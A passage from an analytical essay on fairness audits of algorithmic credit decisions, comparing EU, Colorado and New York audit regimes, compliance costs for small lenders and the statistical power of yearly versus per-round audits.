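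Access to data has improved in some places. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms to study risks to society. An auditor also cannot compare groups if nobody may record who belongs to them. The AI Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data such as ethnicity where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Amendments in 2026 extended this permission to companies that use such systems and to other AI systems, with the same safeguards.

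Costanza-Chock and colleagues also recommend involving the people a system is most likely to harm and setting up standard ways to report harm. These people can offer a view of which applicants are similar, which a table of approval rates doesn't show. An audit by rejected applicants could enforce a different standard from one by a credit analyst, even if both cost the same.

A yearly schedule is also not tied to changes in the system. Facchini's proposal to audit after each change of model would suit a company that replaces its model twice a year, but the lender changes its policy after every round and would need an audit each time. Colorado's law does require developers to notify their customers of any update likely to affect the system's outputs, and that notice could trigger a new test.

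### Small firms

The usual argument against frequent audits is that much of the cost is fixed. A compliance bill of €40,400 comes to about 20 cents per applicant for a lender with 200,000 applicants and about €20 for one with 2,000. If the small lender had to pay that amount every month instead of once, it would soon spend more on compliance than it earns from its loans.

Small firms also get less information for the money. Among 2,000 applicants, a category that makes up 2 percent has 40 members. If the lender approves half of the largest group, an audit has an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap only if the gap exceeds about 22 percentage points. Splitting the year's applicants into twelve audits would leave three or four members of that category in each, too few to detect almost any gap.

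Business groups add that lawmakers often don't know what their rules cost. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, says that Colorado has published no quantitative analysis of what its rules would cost, and asks that the first duties take effect at least twelve months after the rules are final. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the EU AI Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the recent changes to the Act mostly cosmetic, because they postpone the burden without reducing it.

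Legislators differ in how much they relieve smaller companies of the burden of compliance. The European Union acknowledged that this burden had become heavier than expected and extended some of its relief for small companies to somewhat larger ones. California exempts businesses with less than about $28 million in revenue unless they handle personal data on a large scale or mainly sell it. Zweifel-Keegan notes that Colorado has no such exemption.

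The case for exempting small firms is weaker than it looks from the cost figures. An unfair refusal harms an applicant equally whether the lender is large or small, and a hundred small lenders can affect as many people as one large one. Many small lenders will use software from the same provider, so one audit of that software can cover them all, with groups large enough to detect moderate gaps. A small random sample could then check for differences in how each lender uses the software, such as its choice of cutoff.

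Frequent monitoring doesn't require frequent full audits. A small lender could add each decision to a running betting test and call in an outside auditor only if the test raised an alarm or the software changed. This would keep costs down, but the test would still take a long time to detect a gap in a group with 40 members a year.

### One audit a year and 8,760 rounds

At one batch an hour, the lender decides on 8,760 batches and about 175,000 applicants a year. The table shows what each schedule would require over all 10,000 rounds if it applied to the lender.

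| Schedule | Independent audits | What people examine | Pairs judged for similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | 1 or 2 | approval rates by group | none |
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | 1 or 2 | procedures and data | none required |
| EU AI Act, credit scoring | none | the provider's own monitoring data | none required |
| Colorado | none | single refusals, on request | none |
| Bechavod's theorem | 10,000 | approval probabilities in every batch | up to 9.5 million |

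The yearly bias audit can cover all 175,000 decisions, enough to detect an average gap of about 2.4 percentage points for a group that makes up 2 percent of applicants, if the lender approves half of everyone else. But because the audit averages over the year, a 10-point gap that opens one month before it raises the yearly figure by only 0.8 points, well within the range of chance. The gap would have to last almost three months before the audit could reliably detect it. If it opened just after an audit, it could continue for a year before anyone calculated the next figure.

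Such an audit also can't teach an online learner individual fairness. A yearly report that women's impact ratio is 0.9 doesn't identify any pair of applicants who were treated unfairly, and it arrives after the learner has changed its policy thousands of times. If the lender convened a panel once a year for a single batch, it would have at most two reports in 10,000 rounds. Even with constants omitted, the formula for one audit per block would allow about 8,400 bad rounds.

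A lender could meet a yearly audit duty and still collect the reports its learner needs, but it would have to pay for those reports separately. For the €40,400 that the Commission allows for compliance, a panel could judge one randomly chosen batch about once a day.
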